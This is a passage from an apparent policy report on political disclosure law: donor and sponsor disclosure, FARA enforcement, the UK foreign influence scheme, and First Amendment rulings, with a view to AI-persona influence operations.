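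The California DISCLOSE Act of 2017 requires many committees to name their top three contributors of $50,000 or more on their advertisements. The names come from the committee's own list of contributors, so a nonprofit can be one of the three unless somebody earmarked the money it passed on. Had the law applied in 2012, one of the names would probably have been Americans for Responsible Leadership. Arizona also requires three names on the advertisement, but they must be original donors.

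Members of Congress have introduced a federal DISCLOSE Act repeatedly since 2010. It passed the House that year and fell one vote short of the 60 it needed to proceed in the Senate. A 2022 attempt ended 49–49. Recent versions would make groups that spend more than $10,000 on campaigns in an election cycle name donors of $10,000 or more, and would list top funders on advertisements. They would also treat many transfers between groups as campaign spending, so a nonprofit in Lakeside's position would have to file its own report, and disclosure would not rely on the last group to ask. Groups could protect other donors by keeping a separate bank account for campaign money. In its December 2026 statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, was still urging Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors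 before election day.

### What the states have enforced

Arizona's Act has done well in court so far. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim that the Act is unconstitutional on its face, but let two nonprofits and two anonymous donors continue with a claim that it violates their own right to speak freely. On September 30 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also upheld the Act (Fischer 2026, *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*). Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona*, a statement from the side that defended the Act, acknowledges that other challenges remain, including one from Republican legislative leaders.

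There is little evidence outside court records. *Dark money, dim light*, an article in the local newsletter Arizona Agenda, counted 204 reports by September 2025. Many listed committees and companies with vague names, which could report that their money came from many gifts under $5,000. One report, from the conservative group Turning Point Action, listed more than $400,000 in spending for a candidate for governor and no donors.

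The Citizens Clean Elections Commission, which enforces the Act, investigates only when somebody complains. Terry Goddard, a former state attorney general who helped draft the measure, told the newsletter that the drafters didn't think the public would support "a new police agency" and expected journalists and rival candidates to watch for violations. Tom Collins, the commission's executive director, said that voting to audit one of the groups would immediately lead to a lawsuit.

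By July 2026 the commission had received five complaints that year, all from Alex Logvin, an IT engineer annoyed by some campaign signs, according to Arizona Agenda. It had not imposed any penalties under the Act. Collins says this is because none of the groups investigated had broken the law. In 2024, Collins dismissed four of five complaints after finding no evidence of original donors above $5,000. Collins may be right, but if a group never asks its intermediaries for their sources, there may be no such evidence to find.

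One of Logvin's complaints, against the committee Fortify AZ, shows what a citizen can trace from public filings. The American Federation for Children, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, gave the committee $250,000 on March 17, 2026, and the committee paid a signature-gathering firm $200,000 the same day. On March 23 the nonprofit gave $1,050,000, and the next day the committee paid the same firm exactly that sum. The committee had no other donors. It had filed its ordinary campaign finance reports, but the state's form has no field for an original source, and Logvin found no report under the Act. Logvin could not trace the money past the nonprofit, because only the nonprofit's own books show whose money it was. The complaint was still pending in July.

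If the commission finds a violation, the penalty is one to three times the hidden amount, or at least $1,257,000 on the complaint's figures. The drafters anticipated that the commission might prefer not to act, so when the possible penalty is above $50,000, it can't dismiss a complaint by claiming discretion over which cases to pursue.

Alaska requires ballot measure groups to report the "true source" of their money. The Alaska Current (2025) reports that Alaska's regulator fined a campaign against the state's voting system and several associated groups $156,000, on top of an earlier $90,000, in a case that included money passed through a fake church. A successor campaign put a similar measure on the November 2026 ballot, which would also repeal and amend rules for groups that spend independently on elections, according to the Alaska Public Offices Commission (2026). A complaint against that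 campaign, described by The Alaska Current (2026), alleges that the billionaire Jeff Yass is the main backer of its largest funder but appears in none of its true-source reports.

### The federal enforcer

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Opening a case takes four votes, so a party-line split blocks it. After a deadlock, the complainant can sue, as CREW did over Crossroads, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2018 and 2021 that courts can't review a dismissal if the commissioners who blocked the case relied on prosecutorial discretion. Those commissioners can therefore prevent review by citing prosecutorial discretion when they explain their vote. Arizona's drafters removed that defence for larger cases.

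The FEC lost its quorum on May 1, 2025. Resignations and President Trump's firing of the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub left it with fewer than the four members it needs, and by October 2025 it had two. It kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging errors, but it could not open investigations, issue advisory opinions or penalise anyone through most of the 2026 midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Because of the delay, a donor who hid behind a nonprofit in 2022 may never be penalised.

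The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members, two from each party. The Senate Rules Committee had advanced them on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). Any one commissioner could block any case, because the FEC needs four votes to act. The agency has also lost many of its experienced staff. The Justice Department can still prosecute deliberate straw donations without the FEC, but it must prove that the donor knew the conduct was illegal. A general gift to a nonprofit usually breaks no law.

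### Companies without owners

Tracing also depends on knowing who owns a company. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them. The register was meant for investigators and banks, not the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business in the country. Investigators looking at the 250 invented companies, or at a real company like W Spann, can still subpoena banks and the firms that set companies up, but only case by case.

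Companies with undisclosed owners can conceal who does a super PAC's work as well as who funds it. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) describes a Campaign Legal Center complaint against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs backed by AI investors. The complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies, which were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center argues that this hid the firms that made the advertisements and sent messages to voters. If one of those firms ran AI agents, the public reports would name the super PAC and a Delaware company, but not the operator.

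## Foreign agent registration

The Foreign Agents Registration Act puts the duty to disclose on whoever does the persuading for a foreign principal, whereas broadcasting and campaign finance law mostly put it on stations, campaigns and the groups that fund them. A firm that runs a hundred AI personas for a foreign ministry has to register with the Justice Department and describe the work, even if it never buys airtime or mentions a candidate.

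Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, much of it German. According to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, published on FARA.us by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, the hope in Congress was that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda. The Act does not stop anyone from promoting a foreign government's views in the United States, whether or not they are paid to do so.

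### Who has to register

Someone becomes a foreign agent by acting at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and doing at least one of these kinds of work for it inside the United States:

- political activities, which means trying to influence officials or any section of the public on American policy or on a foreign government's interests;
- publicity, public relations or political consulting;
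- collecting or handing out money;
- representing the foreign principal before federal officials.

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, foreign principals include companies and private individuals as well as governments and political parties. The Act also covers people who act for an intermediary that a foreign principal supervises or mostly funds, so hiring a subcontractor doesn't remove the duty to register. Unlike sponsor identification and donor disclosure rules, which apply when money is involved, the Act can apply to someone who took direction but was not paid.

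Several exemptions narrow the registration requirement. People doing private, nonpolitical business for a foreign company don't have to register. Neither do people whose work does not serve "predominantly a foreign interest", an exemption that many companies and nonprofits rely on. Lawyers are exempt when they openly represent a foreign client in court. Unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary, lobbyists for foreign companies can register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which requires much less detail. Diplomats and people engaged in genuine religious, academic or artistic work are also exempt.

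The Justice Department has interpreted some of the exemptions from foreign agent registration strictly. In November 2024 it published an opinion that a law firm had to register because a foreign nonprofit was funding its lawsuits in American courts, according to Morrison Foerster's *FARA Unit Takes Aim at Foreign Litigation Funding and Commercial Exemption* (2024). The department refused the firm both the legal and commercial exemptions.

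A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). "Wilful" means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Wilfully leaving a label off is a lesser offence, with a maximum of six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. When the department can't prove wilfulness, it can only ask a court to order compliance.

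### What counts as a request

"Order", "direction" and "control" imply authority over the agent. "Request" is much weaker, and in 1982 the federal appeals court in New York had to decide how weak. The Irish Northern Aid Committee, which raised money in the United States for the republican side in Northern Ireland, had registered and named a relief committee in Belfast as its foreign principal. The Justice Department wanted it to name the Irish Republican Army.

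The court held that a person can be a foreign agent without being under anyone's control. Ordinary agency law requires control because it determines when one person can bind another to a contract, whereas the Act is concerned only with whether the public should know about a relationship. The court placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea", and considered whether the foreign principal had singled out the people it was asking and how specific a course of action it wanted. Under this approach, a foreign leader who urges all Americans of a certain descent to support the old country doesn't make them foreign agents.

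In 2019 a federal judge in Florida applied a broad reading of the Foreign Agents Registration Act to RM Broadcasting, a company that placed Russian state radio on a Washington station. The judge ruled that the company had to register even though it chose none of the words in the programmes.

The department has refused to narrow the test. In its proposal to revise the Act's regulations (Federal Register, 2025), it reports that three commenters wanted the ordinary definition of agency, and others wanted to require that the foreign principal have "some level of power" over the person it asked. The department answered that the statute and the courts both define agency more broadly. It also declined to turn its 2020 guidance, which lists factors to weigh, into a regulation, saying that each case depends on its facts. People who are unsure can ask for an advisory opinion.

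FARA advisory opinions can be hard to use. *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms* (Kelner, 2023) describes one that might affect technology companies hosting and supporting content for foreign entities but that gives them little guidance on how to respond.

The request test is the closest thing in existing law to a rule about configuring a speaker. It depends on whether somebody asked a particular recipient to follow a particular course of action, even if the request left the wording open. Operators usually leave the wording to the model, so nobody would be responsible if responsibility depended on choosing the words.

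Suppose a trade official at an embassy writes to a texting firm that it would help if voters in Ohio heard how a proposed tariff would hurt them. The firm writes a persona file, and a model composes 40,000 conversations. The firm is very likely a foreign agent, even though neither it nor the embassy chose the sentences. If the official instead only gives a speech urging friends of the country to speak up about the tariff, a hobbyist who hears it and sets an AI agent to work probably does not have to register.

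The comparison is limited because only a person or organisation can be a foreign agent. The request that matters in the example is therefore the embassy's request to the firm. The firm's instructions to its software are evidence of what the firm did, but they have no legal status of their own under the Act.

In 2024 the Department of Justice indicted Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at think tanks, alleging that South Korean officials had paid her to write articles conveying positions and phrases that their government supplied. Terry argued that prosecutors had unfairly singled out work allegedly done for a close ally, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). In October 2026 the department halted the prosecution under an agreement with the defence, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*, so no jury will decide whether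 supplying the positions and some of the phrases was enough to require her to register.

### Filings and labels

A new foreign agent has ten days to register with the Department of Justice. It must file its contract with the foreign principal, or a description of the arrangement if it is unwritten, and then report every six months on its activities, income and spending. The department publishes the filings and can inspect the agent's books, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

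*Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that on October 28, 2026, six days before the midterm elections, the Virginia marketing firm Starboard disclosed a $500,000 contract to influence Americans on behalf of Israel. The filing names the intermediary, a Tel Aviv influencer-marketing firm called LDRS Group, and describes 120 days of audience building, content distribution and polling, with a deliverable called "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice". Clock Tower X, another firm registered for Israel, disclosed plans to influence what chatbots answer. A reporter can learn all of this within days, but someone who sees one of the posts has to depend on the label.

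The Act requires informational materials to carry a "conspicuous statement" that the foreign agent is distributing them on behalf of the foreign principal and that more information is on file with the Justice Department. Until 1995 the statutory term for these materials was "political propaganda", which the Supreme Court allowed in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Congress replaced it with "informational materials" but did not define the new term. According to Saul Ewing, a Senate amendment that would have added a definition was left out of the defence bill that became law in December 2025.

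Foreign agents must also send the department copies of material meant for two or more people within 48 hours of starting to distribute it. A reply that a model writes for a single voter may therefore not need filing, although it still needs the label.

Compliance with these duties is hard to measure. Responsible Statecraft's *Foreign agent disclosures already down more than 30%* (2025) reports that filings of informational materials fell by more than 30% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, and links the fall to the government's announcement that enforcement was no longer a priority. But Saul Ewing found slightly more registrations in 2025 than in 2024. The fall in filings may mean that foreign agents produced less material or that they filed less of what they produced.

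### A law that prosecutors seldom used

The criminal record is short, and most of it is old. These are the counts by FARA.us:

| Period | Criminal cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War era | 19 | 36 of 61 defendants convicted |
| 1946–1966 | 12 | 13 of 27 defendants convicted |
| 1967–1987 | 2 | No convictions under the Act |
| 1988–2018 | 10 | 10 convictions or guilty pleas |

Four of the ten cases in the last row date from 2018. In a 2016 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general counted seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. The audit found that officials disagreed about the Act's purpose, had no overall strategy for enforcing it, and had limited means of forcing people to hand over information in civil matters. A regulator with little power to demand records has to rely largely on what foreign agents choose to file, much as a radio station relies on what a buyer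 of airtime tells it.

Enforcement increased after the audit, especially once Special Counsel Robert Mueller began investigating Russian interference in 2017. Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included violating the Act by not disclosing his work for Ukraine's government. Most of the cases that followed were about private lobbying.

A few involved public speech. Barry Bennett, a consultant, had registered as an agent of Qatar and then set up a front company called Yemen Watch with a partner, Douglas Watts. It spent $773,000 on a campaign against Saudi Arabia that included social media posts, opinion articles, a documentary series and direct mail. Neither man disclosed the campaign in Bennett's filings. In January 2024, Bennett accepted a fine of $100,000 and Watts a fine of $25,000 to avoid prosecution.

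### The Internet Research Agency

In February 2018 Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies over an operation that the Internet Research Agency ran from St Petersburg. The agency's staff posed as American activists on social media, stole real people's identities, bought advertisements and organised rallies. By September 2016 the wider project had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

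The management methods described in the indictment resemble configuring an AI agent. Managers gave staff themes, told them which candidates to attack and which to support, and left them to write the posts. When a reviewer thought the Facebook group "Secured Borders" criticised Hillary Clinton too little, the person running it was told to criticise her more. A model with a persona file could now replace most of those staff, but not the managers.

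The main charge in Mueller's indictment was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce election, foreign agent and visa rules. The indictment did not charge anyone directly with failing to register as a foreign agent. Concord Management, one of the companies charged, hired American lawyers to contest the case, and the Justice Department dropped the charges against it in 2020, shortly before trial. Prosecutors argued that Concord was using the case to obtain sensitive evidence while facing no real prospect of punishment. The indictment, issued 15 months after the election, gave the public a detailed account of who had been speaking.

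### Wynn

In May 2022 the Justice Department sued the casino owner Steve Wynn to make him register as a foreign agent. It alleged that in 2017 he had passed on the Chinese government's request that President Trump return a Chinese businessman who had fled to the United States. Wynn denied acting for China. Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists’ FARA Violations* describes the suit as the department's first of its kind in more than thirty years.

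A district judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit to make Steve Wynn register as a foreign agent, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in June 2024. It held that the duty to register ends when the relationship ends, so a court can't order someone to register for past work. The department asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused that December. The ruling binds only courts in Washington, though the law firm Saul Ewing expects judges elsewhere to follow it.

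An operator can quickly delete its accounts and end a contract. Under *Wynn*, a civil suit cannot then force it to disclose for whom it ran the accounts. The Justice Department can still prosecute for five years after the last act, but it has to prove wilfulness. The proposed bipartisan Foreign Agents Transparency Act would let the department order people to register after their work as foreign agents has ended.

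### Tenet Media

On September 4, 2024, federal prosecutors in New York indicted Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, two Moscow employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The indictment accused them of secretly funding and directing Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known conservative commentators.

RT sent Tenet nearly $10 million, about 90% of the money Tenet received. It used shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, with some transfers described as payments for electronics. Tenet passed most of the money on to the commentators' production companies. One agreement offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Tenet posted about 2,000 videos, and none disclosed its connection to RT.

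To explain the generous pay, Tenet's founders told the commentators that the backer was a European financier named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. When one commentator asked to know more about him, the commentator received an invented profile. According to the indictment, the founders called their investors "the Russians" among themselves.

RT's employees also influenced the content. Afanasyeva worked with Tenet's staff under false names, and she used one of them to request coverage blaming Ukraine and the United States after gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. A Tenet founder agreed to raise the request with a commentator. The commentators mostly chose their own words, though, and RT seems to have picked these commentators because their views already suited it.

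The commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, said they had been deceived, and the government's account mostly supports them. Hacking But Legal points out that prosecutors have to prove a person knew about the foreign principal, so a speaker who has been lied to can't be guilty. The indictment did not charge the founders or the company. It charged two people in Moscow, who will probably never stand trial.

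The case depended on the messages and bank records that a company with employees produces. A foreign government that runs AI personas doesn't have to recruit commentators, so it doesn't need to invent a financier, and fewer people can later describe what happened.

### Since 2025

On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the unit that administers the Act to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance, and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The Justice Department cited her memo when it dropped foreign agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar that August. The law firm Saul Ewing found no significant new prosecutions under the Act in 2025.

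Older cases continued. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the musician Pras Michel to 14 years for crimes that included unregistered lobbying for China. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of failing to register as a foreign agent for his work under a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company.

Prosecutors have also used section 951 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to act for a foreign government in the United States without notifying the attorney general. Section 951 has no public register and doesn't cover private foreign principals. Most cases under it involve spying or something like it. In November 2026, for instance, the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges over alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley company. But Mondaq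 describes a case, which ended in a guilty plea in 2026, involving a supposed local news site for Chinese Americans that ran material created by the Chinese government without disclosing the source. Covert publishing can evidently still lead to charges under Bondi's policy.

The January 2025 proposal to revise the Act's regulations is still pending. It would modernise the labelling rules for social media and restrict the commercial exemption, which currently excludes only work that "directly" promotes a foreign government's interests. In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department expects to clarify how to label digital media and to widen exemptions that companies and law firms use, but it gave no date.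 Until it issues a final rule, operators have to work out for themselves where to put the statement in a short post or a text conversation.

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued an unusual public warning that undisclosed foreign agents face civil and criminal liability. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that more enforcement may follow.

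States have started to pass their own versions, six of which took effect in 2025. The Texas and Louisiana laws cover lobbying for foreign adversaries, and Florida's restricts charitable fundraising. Arkansas, Nebraska and Oklahoma require people who act for certain foreign principals to register, which could include an operator that posts on a principal's behalf. Arkansas lets anyone file a complaint, but limits the penalty to $2,000 per violation.

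### Selective enforcement

The Act is broad and prosecutors rarely use it, so they have wide discretion over whom to pursue. Critics fear that they will choose speakers the government dislikes. In 1951 the Justice Department indicted the writer and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which had campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them because prosecutors had not shown that the group, which had dissolved by then, had acted for a foreign principal.

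The worry now concerns a presidential memorandum of September 25, 2025, on domestic terrorism and political violence, in which President Trump directed the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate possible violations of the Act by nonprofits and by Americans with close foreign ties. The same day, according to Hacking But Legal, the department announced an inquiry into the Open Society Foundations, which fund liberal causes. Three months later, 26 Republican state attorneys general asked the department to investigate two climate groups. Saul Ewing reported in May 2026 that the memorandum had led to no prosecutions. But an investigation is expensive for a nonprofit even if it ends without charges.

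Selective enforcement can also mean leniency. Presidents Trump and Biden have both pardoned people accused of foreign agent offences. The Justice Department told AJ+, a media outlet affiliated with Qatar's Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. AJ+ did not register and was not sued, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*.

Other governments have cited the U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act to justify laws against their critics. Russia's 2012 law required nonprofits that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as foreign agents, and later amendments extended it to news outlets and individuals. In 2025 Georgia adopted what its government described as a translation of the American Act, and independent media and civil society groups expected the law to be used against them.

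Defenders reply that the American law requires disclosure without prohibiting anything, and that foreign money does not make someone a foreign agent unless there is also an order, request or some form of direction. This distinguishes the American law from Russia's fairly well. It distinguishes it less well from Georgia's, which has nearly the same wording, so the protection has to come from courts and prosecutors. The FRONT Act, a bill in Congress, would also weaken the distinction by treating some nonprofits as foreign agents because they receive money from countries such as China and Russia.

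Hacking But Legal credits the legal scholar Eugene Volokh with the strongest case against new laws of this kind, including the argument that they invite selective enforcement. It proposes letting investigators open a case only on evidence of a payment, a contract, a false filing or an instruction, never because of what somebody said. This rule would stop an official from starting with an unwelcome opinion and looking for a foreign connection. It would also rule out investigations that start from a suspicious network of accounts, which is often all outsiders can see of an operator.

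### The British scheme

The United Kingdom's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on July 1, 2025, under the National Security Act 2023. People must register if a foreign power directs them to carry out political influence activities in the UK. The duty extends to almost any activity directed by Russia or Iran, which the government has placed on an "enhanced tier."

The scheme is narrower than the American Act in two ways. It applies only to foreign powers, meaning governments and their agencies and ruling parties, so it does not cover a foreign company or billionaire. It also requires a "direction", which official guidance accepts may be phrased as a request, but only if it is backed by a contract, payment, threat or similar pressure. The embassy in the tariff example would be directing the texting firm if it paid for the work. If it only asked a sympathetic volunteer for a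 favour, the volunteer would probably have no duty to register in Britain but might have one in the United States.

American law requires both a label and a filing, but in Britain a label can make the filing unnecessary. A public communication does not count as political influence activity there if it is reasonably clear from the communication itself that a foreign power is behind it. An operator posting for a foreign government can therefore avoid registering its ordinary posts by making every persona identify that government.

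## Court rulings on compelled disclosure and anonymous speech

Sponsor identification, donor disclosure and foreign agent registration rules all require people to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. In the United States, the First Amendment limits such rules because the Supreme Court treats the choice to leave something out of a message as part of the freedom of speech. The Court has protected anonymous political writing, but it has also let governments require campaigns and their backers to reveal who paid. An operator who wants to stay anonymous would rely on the cases about unsigned leaflets, and a regulator on those about campaign money.

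### Unsigned leaflets

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on all handbills that did not carry the names and addresses of the people behind them. The leaflets in the case urged a boycott of merchants accused of discriminating in hiring. Justice Hugo Black wrote that persecuted groups have sometimes had to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all".

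The U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Com'n* (1995) extended protection for anonymous speech to election literature. In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on election literature. The Court ruled against Ohio by seven votes to two.

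Ohio argued that voters needed to know who wrote campaign literature. The Court answered that an author may include or omit their name like any other part of a document, and that a reader learns very little from a stranger's name. Ohio also argued that the law helped it catch fraud and libel. The Court accepted that this interest was legitimate, but Ohio already had specific laws against false campaign statements. The ban on unsigned literature was much broader. It applied to truthful leaflets, to people acting alone with modest resources, to ballot questions as well as candidates, and to leaflets handed out months before a vote.

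The opinion also quotes a New York judge who trusted readers to make allowances for an unsigned leaflet because they "can see it is anonymous". This reasoning fits an AI persona badly, because a persona has a name, a face and a posting history, so readers don't know to make allowances. However, McIntyre's signature suggested a group of parents when she had acted almost alone, and the Court did not hold that against her.

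In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), Justice Scalia noted in dissent that every state except California had some version of Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. Justice Ginsburg, concurring, wrote that states might still require speakers to identify themselves in "larger circumstances", which she did not specify.

### Money spent on elections

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Court upheld federal rules that required campaigns and independent spenders to disclose contributions and spending. It reasoned that disclosure helps voters see who is backing a candidate, deters corruption, and provides evidence for enforcing contribution limits. The Court allowed for exemptions where a group can show a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its supporters to threats, harassment or reprisals, and the Socialist Workers Party won one in 1982.

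*McConnell v. FEC* (2003) upheld similar rules for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. The Court was concerned about groups with misleading names, such as Citizens for Better Medicare, which drug manufacturers had funded. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) freed corporations to spend on elections, but it also upheld, by eight votes to one, disclaimer and reporting requirements for advertisements promoting a film about Hillary Clinton. The majority reasoned that disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking and helps voters judge the message.

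McIntyre's lawyers had to explain why she could stay anonymous when campaign donors could not. According to the FEC's summary of the ruling, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, the Court called reporting one's spending "a far cry from compelled self-identification on all election-related writings". The Court added that the *Buckley* disclosure rules covered only candidate elections, where money might corrupt the winner.

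Later cases have weakened the distinction between requiring a report and requiring a label, since *Citizens United* upheld required labels on the advertisements themselves. Courts of appeals have also upheld disclosure rules for ballot measures. The law still distinguishes a person's own writing from organised spending above a threshold. That distinction worked for human speakers because reaching many voters used to cost a lot. An operator with free accounts can stay below a spending threshold, so a very large operation can receive the protection *McIntyre* gave to an individual's anonymous leaflets.

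### Labels, scripts and donor lists

*Meese v. Keene* (1987) is the main ruling on labels for foreign agents' material. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, but feared damage to his reputation because the Foreign Agents Registration Act then classed them as "political propaganda". The Court upheld the term by five votes to three, partly because the Act did not ban the films or require changes to them, and Keene could tell audiences anything he liked about them.

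In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Court held that the First Amendment protects speakers from compelled statements of fact as much as from compelled statements of opinion. In a footnote, it said the state could still require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. This is probably the closest the Court has come to approving a rule that an agent must disclose whom it works for.

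In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require people collecting signatures for ballot petitions to wear name badges while talking to voters. The Court did not object to requiring collectors to file an affidavit with their name and address later, because that did not expose them to harassment in the middle of an argument.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court rejected two notices that California required from pregnancy centres opposed to abortion. One told clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The other, required in a centre's advertisements, stated that the centre had no medical licence. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages, which the Court thought would drown out the centre's own message.

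In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule that made charities give the state attorney general the names of their largest donors. The lists were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, and its investigators rarely used them. Chief Justice John Roberts found a "dramatic mismatch" between the state's goal and the information it collected (Gibson Dunn, 2021). A law that made every owner of an AI agent register with the state, in case one of them later misbehaved, would have much the same defect.

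### The test in steps

The meaning of "exacting scrutiny" has shifted, which has caused confusion. In *McIntyre* it required an "overriding" state interest, which is close to the strictest test. In the campaign finance cases it requires a substantial relation to an important interest. According to SCOTUSblog, Roberts added narrow tailoring in the 2021 case, so a rule must closely fit the problem but need not be the least restrictive one available. Only Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Thomas wanted strict scrutiny, while Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the question open, according to the ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*.

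Lower courts now do roughly the following:

1. If the speech proposes a sale, the government may require factual, uncontroversial information that is reasonably related to preventing deception, unless the requirement is unduly burdensome. This is the *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements.
2. If the rule makes people disclose who paid for election speech, the court applies exacting scrutiny.
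3. If the rule puts other words into noncommercial speech, or applies because of the speech's topic or viewpoint, the court usually applies strict scrutiny. The government then needs a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.
4. Under any of these tests, a label that takes up too much of the message can fail for that reason alone.
5. A speaker who faces a real risk of reprisals can ask for an exemption even if the rule is valid for everyone else.

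### Where the appeals courts draw the line

| Ruling | Who had to disclose | What they had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (First Circuit, 2021) | Groups spending $1,000 or more a year on Rhode Island election advertising | Donors of $1,000 or more, with the top five named on the advertisement | Upheld |
| *No on E v. Chiu* (Ninth Circuit, 2023) | Campaign committees in San Francisco | Top three contributors on the advertisement, plus the main donors to any contributor that is itself a committee | Court refused to block it |
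| *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (Tenth Circuit, 2023) | A gun rights group that ran a radio advertisement | Donors whose gifts "relate to" the advertisement | Unconstitutional as applied to the group |
| *Washington Post v. McManus* (Fourth Circuit, 2019) | News sites that sold political advertisements | Buyers' details, published within 48 hours, with records open to state inspectors | Court blocked it for the publishers who sued |

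The court upheld the Rhode Island law because it had spending thresholds, applied only near elections, and let donors opt out of having their money used for campaign advertising. San Francisco's rule went further by requiring ads to name the donors behind a contributing committee, so that a committee with a reassuring name could not hide its backers. Several Ninth Circuit judges thought the required disclosure took up too much of the advertisement and wanted the full court to rehear the case, but they were outvoted.

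Wyoming lost because its law did not explain how a group that raises money for general purposes should decide which gifts "relate to" one advertisement. The Tenth Circuit suggested that an earmarking rule would be better tailored, but donors can easily avoid such a rule, as in the Lakeside example. Arizona's original-source rule avoids this problem and has so far survived in court.

*McManus* is the main ruling against putting the duty on publishers. Maryland passed its law after the Russian operation of 2016, which relied mostly on free posts that the law did not cover. The state had no evidence that the operation had bought advertisements on newspaper sites, yet publishers who had done nothing wrong had to bear the cost of the law. Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Maryland rather than comply. The Fourth Circuit thought that a state should normally get this information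 from the people who pay for the speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's questions for buyers of airtime, but broadcasters, unlike social media companies and model vendors, have held licences on public-interest conditions for decades.

### Election deepfake laws

Most of the rulings on AI and political speech concern fabricated images, video or audio of candidates. The laws at issue depend on whether the depicted event happened, not on who made the depiction, so the rulings are only indirect evidence about operator disclosure.

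California's AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it, and exempted satire only if it carried a label disclosing the manipulation. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in court along with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another plaintiff. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for all three in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

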